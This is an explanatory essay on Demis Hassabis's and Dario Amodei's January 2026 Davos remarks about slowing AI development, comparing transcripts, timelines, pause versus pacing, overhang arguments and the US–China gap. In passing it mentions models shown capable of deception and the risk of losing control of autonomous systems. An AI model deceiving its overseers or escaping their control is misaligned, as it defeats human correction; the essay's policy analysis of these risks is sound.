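# Hassabis and Amodei on slowing AI development, Davos, January 2026

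## The Davos conversation and what was said in it

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said they would like AI to develop more slowly. Neither offered to slow his own company down. Hassabis said a slower pace would take coordination, and Amodei said foreign rivals made it impossible. These remarks took up a small part of a half-hour public session, and news outlets have since reported them in different versions, in one case attributing them to the wrong man.

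The session was titled "The Day After AGI". Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), a transcript with a summary, lists it for 20 January, from 12:30 to 13:00. *Safety vs speed* (Mathur, 2026), a Hindustan Times report, includes a Reuters photograph of Hassabis and Amodei on stage, also dated 20 January.

Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought. His teams built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. Amodei worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and presents itself as focused on safety. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, is editor-in-chief of The Economist. She had interviewed both men together in Paris a year earlier, and she began by asking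 each whether he stood by the forecast he had made there.

Hassabis and Amodei are direct competitors, and although both wanted AI development to slow down, they spent part of the half-hour talking with satisfaction about how quickly their businesses were moving. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, to about $10 billion in 2025, and Minton Beddoes mentioned that the company was raising money at an extraordinary valuation. Hassabis talked about bringing a start-up's intensity back to Google's research and getting new models into Google's products faster and faster.

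Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do all, or nearly all, the cognitive work a human can, but definitions vary. *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026) transcribes both the Paris and Davos talks. In Paris, Amodei described a model that matches a Nobel laureate across many fields and can do anything a person can do remotely, including tasks that take months. Hassabis wanted a system with every cognitive capability humans have, and at Davos he included working robotics. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the Forum who introduced the session for its podcast, gave a less demanding definition of human-like performance across a range of digital settings. He said some systems already meet that definition to some extent. The companies trying to reach AGI compete through their frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

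On stage, "closing the loop" meant AI systems building their successors with little or no human help. Larsen gave podcast listeners a milder definition, a system that acts, looks at the result and adjusts. That describes almost any AI agent, and it is not what worried Hassabis and Amodei. If the loop closes, each generation of models shortens the wait for the next. Minton Beddoes called this the crux of whether the first company to get there takes everything or the followers can still catch up.

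### The two timelines

In Paris, Amodei had guessed that a Nobel-level model would arrive in 2026 or 2027. At Davos he thought that guess would prove close, and later in the session he spoke of AI becoming better than humans at everything in perhaps one to two years, "maybe a little longer than that".

Amodei reasoned that companies would make models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to produce the next generation faster, which would in turn speed up the one after it. He could already see the first step at Anthropic, where some engineers had told him that they no longer write code but edit what the model writes. He guessed that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from end to end. He could not say how quickly the rest of the loop would follow, because AI cannot speed up every part of it, and he mentioned chips,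 chip manufacturing and model training time. He could easily imagine it taking a few years but found it very hard to imagine it taking longer.

Hassabis kept to the forecast he had given in Paris, a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He agreed that coding and mathematics were moving fast, which he attributed to their output being verifiable. A program passes its tests or fails them, so a model can practise against a clear answer. In much of natural science, checking a predicted compound or a claim about physics may require an experiment, which takes time however fast the computer is. He also saw a gap at the highest level of science, where the hard part is coming up with the question or hypothesis in the first place. In Paris he had doubted that any system of the time could have invented general relativity from what Einstein knew, and had said that a machine could play Go superbly without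 being able to invent a game as beautiful. He suspected there were "one or two missing ingredients". He thought the self-improvement loop could work in coding and mathematics, but said it was unknown whether it could close fully. Some messier domains might need AGI before AI could improve itself there, and hardware may limit the pace in robotics.

He gave more detail to Emily Chang of Bloomberg, who also interviewed him at Davos. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of that interview, he wanted systems that are consistent and keep learning after their training ends. An agent that handles 95% of a task well is of little use to someone who wants to hand over the whole task. He guessed that AGI might need fewer than five further breakthroughs.

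On stage, Hassabis also gave a second figure, five to ten years, which Fortune (2026) reported as his estimate for genuine human-level AGI. The two figures don't quite match, because an even chance by 2030 puts the midpoint of his forecast at the near end of that range. The second figure matters more for what followed, because Amodei meant five to ten years when he spoke of slowing down to "Demis's timeline". That is about five times as long as Amodei's own estimate of one to two years.

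Amodei thought the difference between them came down to how fast the loop closes on coding. They also seem to differ partly over definitions. A system could do everything a person does through a computer, and so satisfy Amodei's Paris description, but still fail Hassabis's test because it lacked robotics or had not produced an original scientific theory. Amodei had said in Paris that his dates were on track if, by the end of 2025, AI was raising the productivity of building AI systems by 50% or more, and that Hassabis was more likely to be right if progress was much slower. Nobody mentioned this test at Davos, although its deadline had passed three weeks before.

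Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of modern neural networks, rejected the whole approach that week. "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs", Fortune quoted him as saying. LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind Claude and, in large part, Google's Gemini. LeCun's new company is instead trying to build "world models", which learn from video how objects and events behave in more abstract terms, without predicting each frame pixel by pixel. If he is right, better coding models will not lead to AGI by themselves, however quickly they improve one another.

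Hassabis took a position between LeCun's and Amodei's. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the Bloomberg interview, he flatly denied that transformers, the design behind language models, were a dead end, but he put the odds that they would be enough on their own at fifty-fifty. At the end of the session with Amodei, he named world models among the problems researchers would have to solve if self-improvement fell short.

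Amodei's guess about code had the nearest date of these forecasts, six to twelve months after the session, or between July 2026 and January 2027. His evidence in January was what some of his own engineers had told him, and they were still editing the model's code and doing "the things around it". A model would have to take over those parts too to do the job from end to end. Even that would not close the loop by itself, because Hassabis found that models also lacked the ability to come up with the question in the first place, which is not a matter of writing code.

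### The exchange on pace

The question of slowing AI development arose from a discussion about jobs. Amodei stood by his forecast that, in as little as one year and at most five, AI could do away with half of all junior office jobs. He said labour markets adapt, as they did when farm workers moved into factories and later into offices, but he feared that compounding progress in AI would be too much for them this time. Hassabis expected the next five years to look more like an ordinary technological change, with new jobs making up for lost ones, but "uncharted territory" after AGI. He was surprised at how few economists were working on what happens then, though he worried more about meaning and purpose than about the economics. Minton Beddoes then asked whether a popular backlash might drive governments to do stupid things.

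Hassabis raised the question of pace in his answer to this. He thought public fear was reasonable and that the industry should show more unequivocal goods like AlphaFold. He then turned to competition, between the companies and between the United States and China, and called international cooperation "vitally needed", for instance on minimum safety standards for deployment. He said a "slightly slower pace than we're currently predicting, even my timelines" might be good, if it could be done, because it would give society the chance to get this right, but that it would require some coordination. In Digital Watch's transcript, he adds that such coordination is hard.

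Hassabis hedged the sentence with "if we can", "maybe" and "slightly", and reports that shorten it tend to leave these words out. But "even my timelines" makes the statement stronger, because it means he wanted more time than his own forecast allowed, and his forecast was already longer than Amodei's.

"I prefer your timelines," Amodei replied. The transcripts differ on what came next. In Digital Watch's version, Hassabis says that it would be better for many reasons, and Amodei concedes the point. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei states his preference and concedes the point without Hassabis speaking in between. Taken alone, the remark is ambiguous in both versions, because a person can hope that someone else's forecast comes true without proposing to do anything about it.

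Minton Beddoes then turned to the state of the world, particularly an American government that wanted to go as fast as possible while selling chips to China. Hassabis has long wished for an AI equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together, and she said this was "a million years" from where the real world stood. Amodei clarified his meaning in his answer. He said Anthropic was one company doing its best in the environment that exists, and repeated that he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished they had five to ten years. He then asked why, if he was right that AGI was possible in one to two years, they couldn't slow down to Hassabis's timeline.

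"Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes.

Amodei said no. He said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out. Minton Beddoes did not ask how they would do that or what was stopping them from starting. She next asked about the American administration's reasons for selling the chips.

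By this point the two men had described slowdowns of quite different sizes. Hassabis's was slight, while Amodei's, on his own forecast, would stretch one or two years into five or ten. Amodei spoke of his as something he wished for but could not have. Neither said what a slower company would do differently, such as whether it would train smaller models, release them later, or wait longer between models.

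Both men wanted the time for more than letting society adapt. Amodei had just finished an essay on the risks of AI, and on stage he previewed the problems it covered: keeping control of autonomous systems smarter than any human, stopping individuals from using AI for things like bioterrorism, stopping states from misusing it, handling the economic effects, and dealing with whatever nobody had thought of yet. He called the situation a crisis that deserved almost all of our effort. Later Minton Beddoes asked about models that had shown themselves capable of deception. Amodei, who rejects the view that disaster is inevitable, said the danger was that everyone would race so fast that there were no guardrails. Hassabis was sure that the best minds, working together with enough time, would solve the technical problem of making AI safe, but he said it would be much harder if separate projects raced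 each other. He thus treated pace as partly a question of technical safety, and he raised it without being asked about speed.

None of this was new to either of them. In the Paris talk, according to Gee's transcript, Amodei had said that almost every decision he made felt "balanced on the edge of a knife", because authoritarian countries could win if he built too slowly and the risks that he and Hassabis had described could prevail if he built too fast. In the same talk, Hassabis had asked for an international research collaboration on the last steps to AGI. At Davos, both men went further and said outright which way they would lean if they had the choice.

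With seconds left, Minton Beddoes asked what would have changed by the time the three of them met again. Amodei said the biggest thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis agreed, and added world models, continual learning and perhaps a breakthrough in robotics. Minton Beddoes said that, based on what he had just said, maybe everyone should hope it took them all a little longer. One of them replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." She told them they could do something about that.

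She never asked the two men for a yes or no on whether they would support a slowdown. Her three interventions on the subject were remarks, and the only real question about slowing down in the half-hour was one Amodei asked himself. Both men said they wanted a slower pace without being pressed, which is some reason to think they meant it. But nobody made them define it, so they could agree with each other without settling what they had agreed to.

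### Who gave the last answer

Accounts differ on who said that a slower arrival would be "better for the world". *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, quotes Hassabis's wish for a slower pace and then presents Amodei as agreeing with him in those words. The two passages are far apart in the transcripts. The "better for the world" line comes at the very end, in answer to Minton Beddoes, while Amodei replied to Hassabis by saying he preferred Hassabis's timelines.

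The World Economic Forum, Digital Watch and Gee transcripts attribute the closing line to Hassabis, while Versolexis, an automatic transcript, attributes it to Amodei. Speaker labels are not fully reliable in any of this material. The Forum warns that speech-recognition software produced its text and that errors are possible. Gee's version leaves out Minton Beddoes's "you could just slow down", so Amodei seems to be arguing with himself. Digital Watch's summary contradicts the transcript below it by crediting the phrase "would be better for the world" to Amodei.

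Still, the case for Hassabis is stronger. Versolexis makes a mistake earlier on, when it includes "I prefer your timelines" in Hassabis's own speech, even though the timelines are his. That makes its last label less trustworthy. The sequence also points to Hassabis. He had just finished speaking when Minton Beddoes made her remark, and she tied it to "what you've just said". The one point in favor of Amodei is that "I would prefer that" sounds like him, since he had already used the same verb twice.

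The general judgment about what would be good for the world was most likely Hassabis's, not Amodei's. That does not make Amodei an opponent of slowing down, since he had said he wished they had five to ten years. But he spoke more narrowly, about which forecast he would like to be true and what stood in the way.

Mathur's impression was nearly the opposite of Transformer's, reporting "divergent views" both on timelines and on the need to slow the pace of innovation. This is fair about timelines, but the transcripts show that the two men had the same preference on slowing down and differed over the obstacle. Hassabis talked about coordination in general terms and mentioned companies as well as countries. Amodei talked about China and treated competition between companies as the easy part.

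### Hassabis's other interviews that week

In the interview at Bloomberg House, Chang asked Hassabis directly whether he would advocate for a pause in work on bigger models, so that regulators could catch up and society could adjust, if every other large AI company, in whatever country, was ready to pause too. "I think so," Hassabis said. He added that it had always been his dream that, as AGI came close, the people building it would collaborate in a scientific way. New Savanna's blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the passage from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

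Transformer describes the condition a little differently, as every company and every country joining in, and places the exchange on "another panel". In Wright's account, Chang mentioned only companies, though companies "around the world" would include Chinese ones. The difference matters somewhat because a pause agreed among companies would have to be set up differently from one signed by governments.

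Hassabis went further here than he did beside Amodei, since a pause would stop development and a "slightly slower pace" would only prolong it. But the hypothetical also made it much easier to agree, because it assumed that every rival would cooperate and he had to say only whether he would then be in favour. His answer is therefore little evidence of how hard he would work to bring about such a pause, and no evidence of what he would do without one.

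Hassabis's answer is consistent with his earlier position, which people sometimes mistake for hostility to pausing. He refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt because, he said, only the signatories would have stopped, and a pause needs the whole world, including China. Chang's question removed that objection by assuming that everyone would pause. His other objections from that time still apply. He had asked who would monitor a pause, and he had worried about an overhang, in which chips and data centres would keep improving while AI research stood still, so that a long pause might end in a sudden jump.

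In the same interview, Stellar Moments reports, Hassabis proposed an international institution modelled on CERN for the final steps towards AGI, where philosophers, social scientists and economists would work with the engineers. He conceded that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". His fallback was cooperation between the heads of the laboratories, and he said he was on good terms with nearly all of them and worked closely with Anthropic on safety and security. He also said the leading Chinese companies were perhaps six months behind the frontier but had yet to show they could innovate beyond it. A six-month lead would give a company little room to stop on its own.

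Hassabis was more relaxed about the matter when he spoke to the news site Semafor. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reported his view that AI was already running into limits on how fast it could accelerate. Components were in short supply, especially the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, and laboratories were publishing less of their research openly. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," Hassabis said, since there was so much else to think through. This kind of slowdown requires no treaty or inspectors, and a company can welcome it while buying all the memory it can get. It lasts only until factories can make enough components to meet demand.

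## What it means to welcome a slowdown

Hassabis took on no obligation when he told Semafor that slower progress might be a good thing. His answer to Emily Chang, however, committed him to stop work on bigger models if every rival agreed to pause. Reports that AI leaders want to slow down treat such remarks as equivalent, although they reflect at least six positions that commit people to very different things.

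| Position | What it obliges the speaker to do | Nearest statement at Davos |
|---|---|---|
| Hoping AGI is far off | Nothing | Amodei's "I prefer your timelines" |
| Preferring a slower pace | Avoid fighting measures that would slow everyone | Hassabis's "slightly slower pace" |
| Conditional slowdown | Say what rivals must do, and slow down once they do it | Amodei on an enforceable agreement |
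| Conditional pause | Stop a defined kind of work once rivals stop | Hassabis's "I think so" |
| Unilateral slowdown | Slow down now and accept the losses | None |
| Slower deployment | Bring AI into use gradually while development continues | Jamie Dimon on phasing AI in |

When Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timelines, he was at first hoping that they were correct. "It's possible he's just right and I'm just wrong," he said in the World Economic Forum transcript, and in that case the world would get its five to ten years without anyone choosing to slow down. He then said, "but assume I'm right". On that assumption, the extra years can come only from people going slower than they could, so he was now talking about a choice.

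Hassabis treated the pace as a choice from the start. Someone who prefers a slower pace needn't slow down alone, but it would be odd for them to lobby against every measure that would slow the whole field. Hassabis came close to offering a conditional slowdown when he added that a slower pace would take coordination, but he did not say that Google DeepMind would slow down if that coordination came about.

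A promise to slow down under certain conditions is nearly worthless if the conditions are vague. Anthropic stated fairly clear ones in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), it suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided its global peers agreed and there were ways to enforce it. At Davos, Amodei had named two conditions. One was an enforceable agreement with China, and the other was an end to chip sales, which would leave only him and Hassabis to come to terms. He was explicit about the obstacle but never quite said that he would slow down if it were removed.

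Amodei has since rejected the conditional pause that Hassabis accepted. Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he also said that developers need to slow down. If he thought a pause was only infeasible, he could still agree to one on condition that everybody joined, but calling it undesirable seems to rule that out. Nobody asked him Chang's question at Davos, but this suggests he and Hassabis would answer it differently.

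No one at Davos committed to a unilateral slowdown. Minton Beddoes suggested one, and Amodei said no. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic later delayed training, which is an example of a unilateral slowdown.

### Slowing only the rollout

Transformer discussed Jamie Dimon alongside Hassabis and Amodei. Dimon runs JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, and Minton Beddoes also interviewed him at Davos. He told her that AI "may go too fast for society". If driverless trucks replaced the country's roughly two million commercial truck drivers all at once, he said, people earning $150,000 a year could end up in jobs that pay $25,000, and there would be civil unrest, according to Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to 'save society'*. He wanted employers to phase the change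 in and governments to help with retraining, relocation and lost income. He also wanted governments to give companies incentives to deploy AI more slowly.

Minton Beddoes asked Dimon whether he wanted the government to tell him he couldn't lay off a lot of people at JPMorgan. In the exchange Banking Dive printed, Dimon replied that "we would agree" if that was what it took to save society. *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people* (Fore, 2026) makes him sound more eager than he was, since he was describing a last resort.

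Dimon was not asking for AI itself to develop more slowly. "You're not going to slow it down," he said in the same answer, according to Fore, just after predicting that AI would cure a lot of cancers. JPMorgan already had about 500 uses for AI, and he thought the bank had to hurry: "if we don't do our job faster, quicker, we'll lose soon." Fortune (2026) reported that in February he again argued for phasing in AI, and he was still talking about jobs.

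A gradual rollout would help with one of the problems Hassabis and Amodei had raised, the shock to employment. It would do little about a model that its developers could not control, because that danger can begin in the laboratory, before the model is released. It would also restrict employers and governments while leaving AI developers free to train whatever they liked. A ban on layoffs is narrower still, because a bank could install AI everywhere at full speed as long as it kept its staff.

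A pause in development would not protect the truck drivers from AI that already exists. Hassabis said on stage that even the people building the models were too busy to explore everything current ones can do. Companies would keep finding new uses for those models long after the pause began.

Dimon's reasoning resembles that of the two AI executives in one respect. He would accept a limit that governments imposed on everyone, but he intended to go faster until they did.

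### How much slower

Taken literally, Amodei's wish to slow down "to Demis's timeline" means developing AI at about a fifth of the pace he expected, with one year becoming five or two years becoming ten. The pace would be 10% of what he expected if one year became ten, and 40% if two years became five, so even the mildest reading would slow the industry by more than half.

Hassabis did not say how much he meant by "slightly". If he meant a 10% slower pace, his forecast of five to ten years would become roughly five and a half to eleven. The same slowdown would add only about six to twelve weeks to Amodei's forecast. A slight slowdown is therefore worth having mainly if Hassabis is right about the timeline.

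These fractions describe the average pace over the whole period, which may differ from the pace in January 2026. Amodei expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the work of building AI. If, for illustration, the pace doubled every six months, eighteen months would bring as much progress as five years at the starting pace. Developers could then extend the eighteen months to five years, the near end of Hassabis's timeline, just by not accelerating. If the pace were constant, they would have to cut it by 70% to do the same.

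Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, drew a similar distinction in a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car already going 65 miles an hour. Amodei's later writing fits the second description. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress "will still seem fast" after the slowdown he was proposing, and that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

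### What the extra time would buy

Hassabis wanted time to get AI right "societally", and he and Amodei both wanted time for technical safety. Extra time helps with each goal in a different way.

A slowdown helps technical safety only if researchers can use the time well. Amodei made this point against the slowdown proposals of 2023, asking in his September essay, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception. He compared studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that by 2026 models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably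 do what people intend.

That is a much smaller request than his wish at Davos. Stretching one or two years into five or ten would add four to eight years, and some critics think the longer delay is closer to what safety needs. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, said that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group did not think researchers were only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Neither side can prove its estimate, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. But if Lifland is right, a developer could use a one-year delay well and still not be ready when it ends.

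A full pause might also make safety research worse. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that researchers would be stuck testing their ideas on GPT-4 or something weaker. This objection is weaker now if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models. It also applies less to a slowdown than to a pause, since researchers would still get new models to study, but less often.

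Jobs and institutions are different, because some adaptation happens without a plan. Students choose other subjects, older workers retire, and legislatures eventually pass laws. Extra years help with all of that, but they don't guarantee a good result. When Dimon proposed help for displaced workers, he and Minton Beddoes agreed that the United States had done very badly at helping people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Globalisation took decades, so lack of time cannot have been the main reason. Hassabis said that even five to ten years "isn't a lot of time", and that few economists had started work on the problem.

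### The cost of waiting

Amodei opened his September essay with a reason to hurry. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. If he is right, any delay will mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this into a general argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive today will die of something, so a patient might reasonably accept a dangerous operation. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. However,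 in the longer passage in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he concludes that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

This argument depends on how much safety improves during the delay, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, or around three-quarters of one percent of everyone alive. Even on the generous assumption that a safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would be worth it for existing people if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about three-quarters of a percentage point. If a year of careful work reduced the risk from 20% to 15%, that would be several times the reduction needed. If the year brought no progress on safety, those people would have died without making anyone else safer.

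Someone can share Bostrom's concern for people alive today and still want to slow down if they think, as Amodei does, that another year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a short delay would prevent very few.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Bostrom's conclusion is badly wrong, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom set out to weigh. He also places a recent paper by Amodei in the accelerationist camp, even though Amodei prefers a slower timeline.

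A slowdown would also delay only some of AI's benefits. Scientists could keep using existing models and would have to wait only for discoveries that need better ones. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the best-known call for a pause, relied on this when it promised a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy what it had already built.

### The letter Hassabis would not sign

That call was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and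 outside experts would write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. Other AI research could continue.

Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, all refused to sign. Hassabis told his biographer why, in a passage of *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) that *williamkiely's shortform* reproduces on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that others would stop or that anyone could monitor them, and he said that a six-month pause would not help. He did not deny the danger, and two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, though he would have liked another sentence about the benefits.

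The signatories had asked for much of what Hassabis found missing. They wanted every key actor to take part, and their longer-term proposals included tracking large pools of computing power. But they had no way to make China or an unwilling company comply, so on this point he disagreed with them mainly about what was achievable.

His other objection, the danger of an overhang, was that a pause could make matters worse even if it held. He asked Mallaby to imagine a moratorium of ten years:

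1. AI research stops, but "everything else would carry on as normal", including the development of better chips and data centres.
2. When the moratorium ends, a given amount of compute costs far less than before. A programming prodigy in his parents' garage has a home computer as powerful as a data centre.
3. Developers can now train much more capable systems at once, without working up to them gradually.
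4. A handful of companies whose leaders know one another no longer control the field, and the world depends on what "random actors" decide to do.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* proposes measuring an overhang by how far leading laboratories could quickly scale up their training compute if willing and allowed. Hassabis was as worried about who would be in the race afterwards as about the jump itself. He said there was some hope at present because there were only a few leading actors.

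One difficulty is that Hassabis tested a six-month proposal with a ten-year example. A reader defending the overhang argument on LessWrong supposed that a three-year pause would see three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing. Even at that generous rate of a factor of four a year, six months would only double what a billion dollars buys, while ten years would multiply it about a million times. Hassabis may be right that six months is too short to be useful and ten years too long to be safe, but that doesn't rule out a pause of some length in between.

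The premise that everything else would carry on as normal is also doubtful. As *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out, a pause would mean less research, less investment in supporting infrastructure and fewer people entering the field. Companies build data centres partly to train larger models, and would presumably build fewer if they could not train them. Chips would still improve somewhat, because people would keep buying them to run existing models and for other purposes. There would probably still be an overhang, but a smaller one than today's rate of chip progress would suggest.

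There is little historical evidence to support Hassabis. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for a parallel to a five-year ban on AI progress that is then completely lifted, and finds none. This is only modest evidence, because few technologies have been totally banned and then suddenly released. Governments could also avoid most of the jump by raising the limit in stages. According to AI Impacts, it is also uncertain whether a laboratory that resumed large training runs would catch up with its old trend or just continue at its old rate from where it had stopped.

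When Hassabis said "I think so" at Davos, he was mostly repeating his old condition. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he had said that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them. He told Chang much the same after his yes, adding that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" without worldwide agreement on at least minimum standards. Agreeing on minimum standards is much less than agreeing to stop, and he did not say which he would insist on. The journalist Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, thought the yes was easy to give because nobody expects the other companies to agree soon.

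A pause that everyone joined could still create an overhang, because in the ten-year example everyone has stopped and the trouble starts when they all begin again. Hassabis may now worry less about this, but it seems more likely that he had a different kind of pause in mind, because he went straight on to his proposal for an AI version of CERN. If a pause led into a project like that, the companies would not go back to racing each other with better chips, and he would have much less reason to fear the overhang. Chang did not ask how long the pause would last or how it would end, so we can't tell from his yes whether he would now accept the six-month pause he turned down in 2023.

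## The argument that no company can slow down alone

Hassabis turned down the 2023 pause partly because he expected only the signatories to stop. Amodei gave much the same reason at Davos when Minton Beddoes told him he could just slow down, though he had only a few seconds for it. He made the case at length in the essay he had previewed on stage, which came out later that month. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". His argument needs four premises:

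1. Rivals are building the same technology at a similar pace.
2. If one developer slows down, a rival gets there first.
3. That outcome is worse than getting there first oneself.
4. Nobody can enforce an agreement for everyone to slow down together.

Amodei wrote that the formula for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought AI was worth too much to them, economically and militarily, and he saw no way to enforce a promise to stop.

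A company that slows down alone achieves almost nothing, because the others carry on. If democracies slow down together, they gain time, but Amodei thinks they would be at the mercy of whoever kept going. His point about companies is also awkward for Anthropic. If others would build AGI nearly as fast without it, the world would lose little of AI's benefit if Anthropic dropped out, so its reason for staying in the race has to be that it makes the result safer.

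Amodei did allow for "a slight moderation". He wrote that if the democracies denied authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment, they would gain a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully, while still going fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". A common legal framework would govern the race between companies within the democracies. In a footnote, he limited the delay to a few years, because after that China would make its own chips.

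This is much less than Amodei had wished for on stage. He also wrote that much stronger action might one day be justified, given better evidence of imminent danger. By September he thought he had that evidence, and he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

### How far behind Chinese developers are

In January 2026, Hassabis estimated that the leading Chinese companies were about six months behind. His estimate is compatible with Amodei's "similar pace", since a developer that starts six months behind and moves equally fast will stay six months behind.

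Later reports disagree on whether the gap has closed. According to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones in performance by 9% in May and 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. One reason was GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which topped a global ranking for coding by AI agents. In October the state-run newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap was around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, Chinese chips that were still maturing and a crackdown on copying from American models.

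A small gap in test scores can correspond to a long gap in time. Suppose the best American model scores 96 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 93. The gap is about 3%, even if American developers needed nine months to gain the last three points. Scores also cover only the models outsiders can test, and companies may have better ones they haven't released.

Still, none of these estimates puts China ahead or years behind. Amodei's claim about rivals was roughly right in January and remained so in late 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. An American company that slowed down would therefore have domestic rivals close beside it and many Chinese rivals some months behind.

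### Spending the lead

A country in the lead can, however, slow down for a while before its rival catches up. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues at full speed. China gains half a month every month, so it catches up after a year. In that year the United States has made six months' worth of progress, which is a delay of six months. If it had stopped completely, China would have caught up in six months, and the delay would have been the same. A six-month lead therefore allows six months of delay, whether the leader slows down or stops. That is useful, but far less than the four to eight extra years Amodei wished for at Davos.

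The calculation assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. Tilmanr and Schaeffer dispute this in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026). They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They think policymakers should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They single out distillation as a source of Chinese progress that may be large and fixable.

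If half of China's progress came from copying, and American companies went at half speed, China would slow to three-quarters of its usual pace. It would then take two years to close a six-month gap, and by then the United States would have delayed its own work by a year. If American companies also blocked the copying, and China found nothing to replace it, both countries would move at half speed and the gap would stay at six months indefinitely. The figure of half is only an illustration, and Chinese developers would surely replace some of what they lost. *America First*, an essay on Substack, proposes measuring the actual proportion of any new model from outside the United States that depends on the public capabilities of American ones. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate. The essay suggests, as speculation, that coordination among American companies might be enough.

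Anthropic has given a reason to think the proportion is substantial. According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, the company said in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly through unauthorised distillation. If so, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would lose part of what was speeding them up. Amodei had argued in January that they would keep going at the same speed. But heavy copying also makes a lead hard to keep, since followers can match in a few months what took the leader a year to develop.

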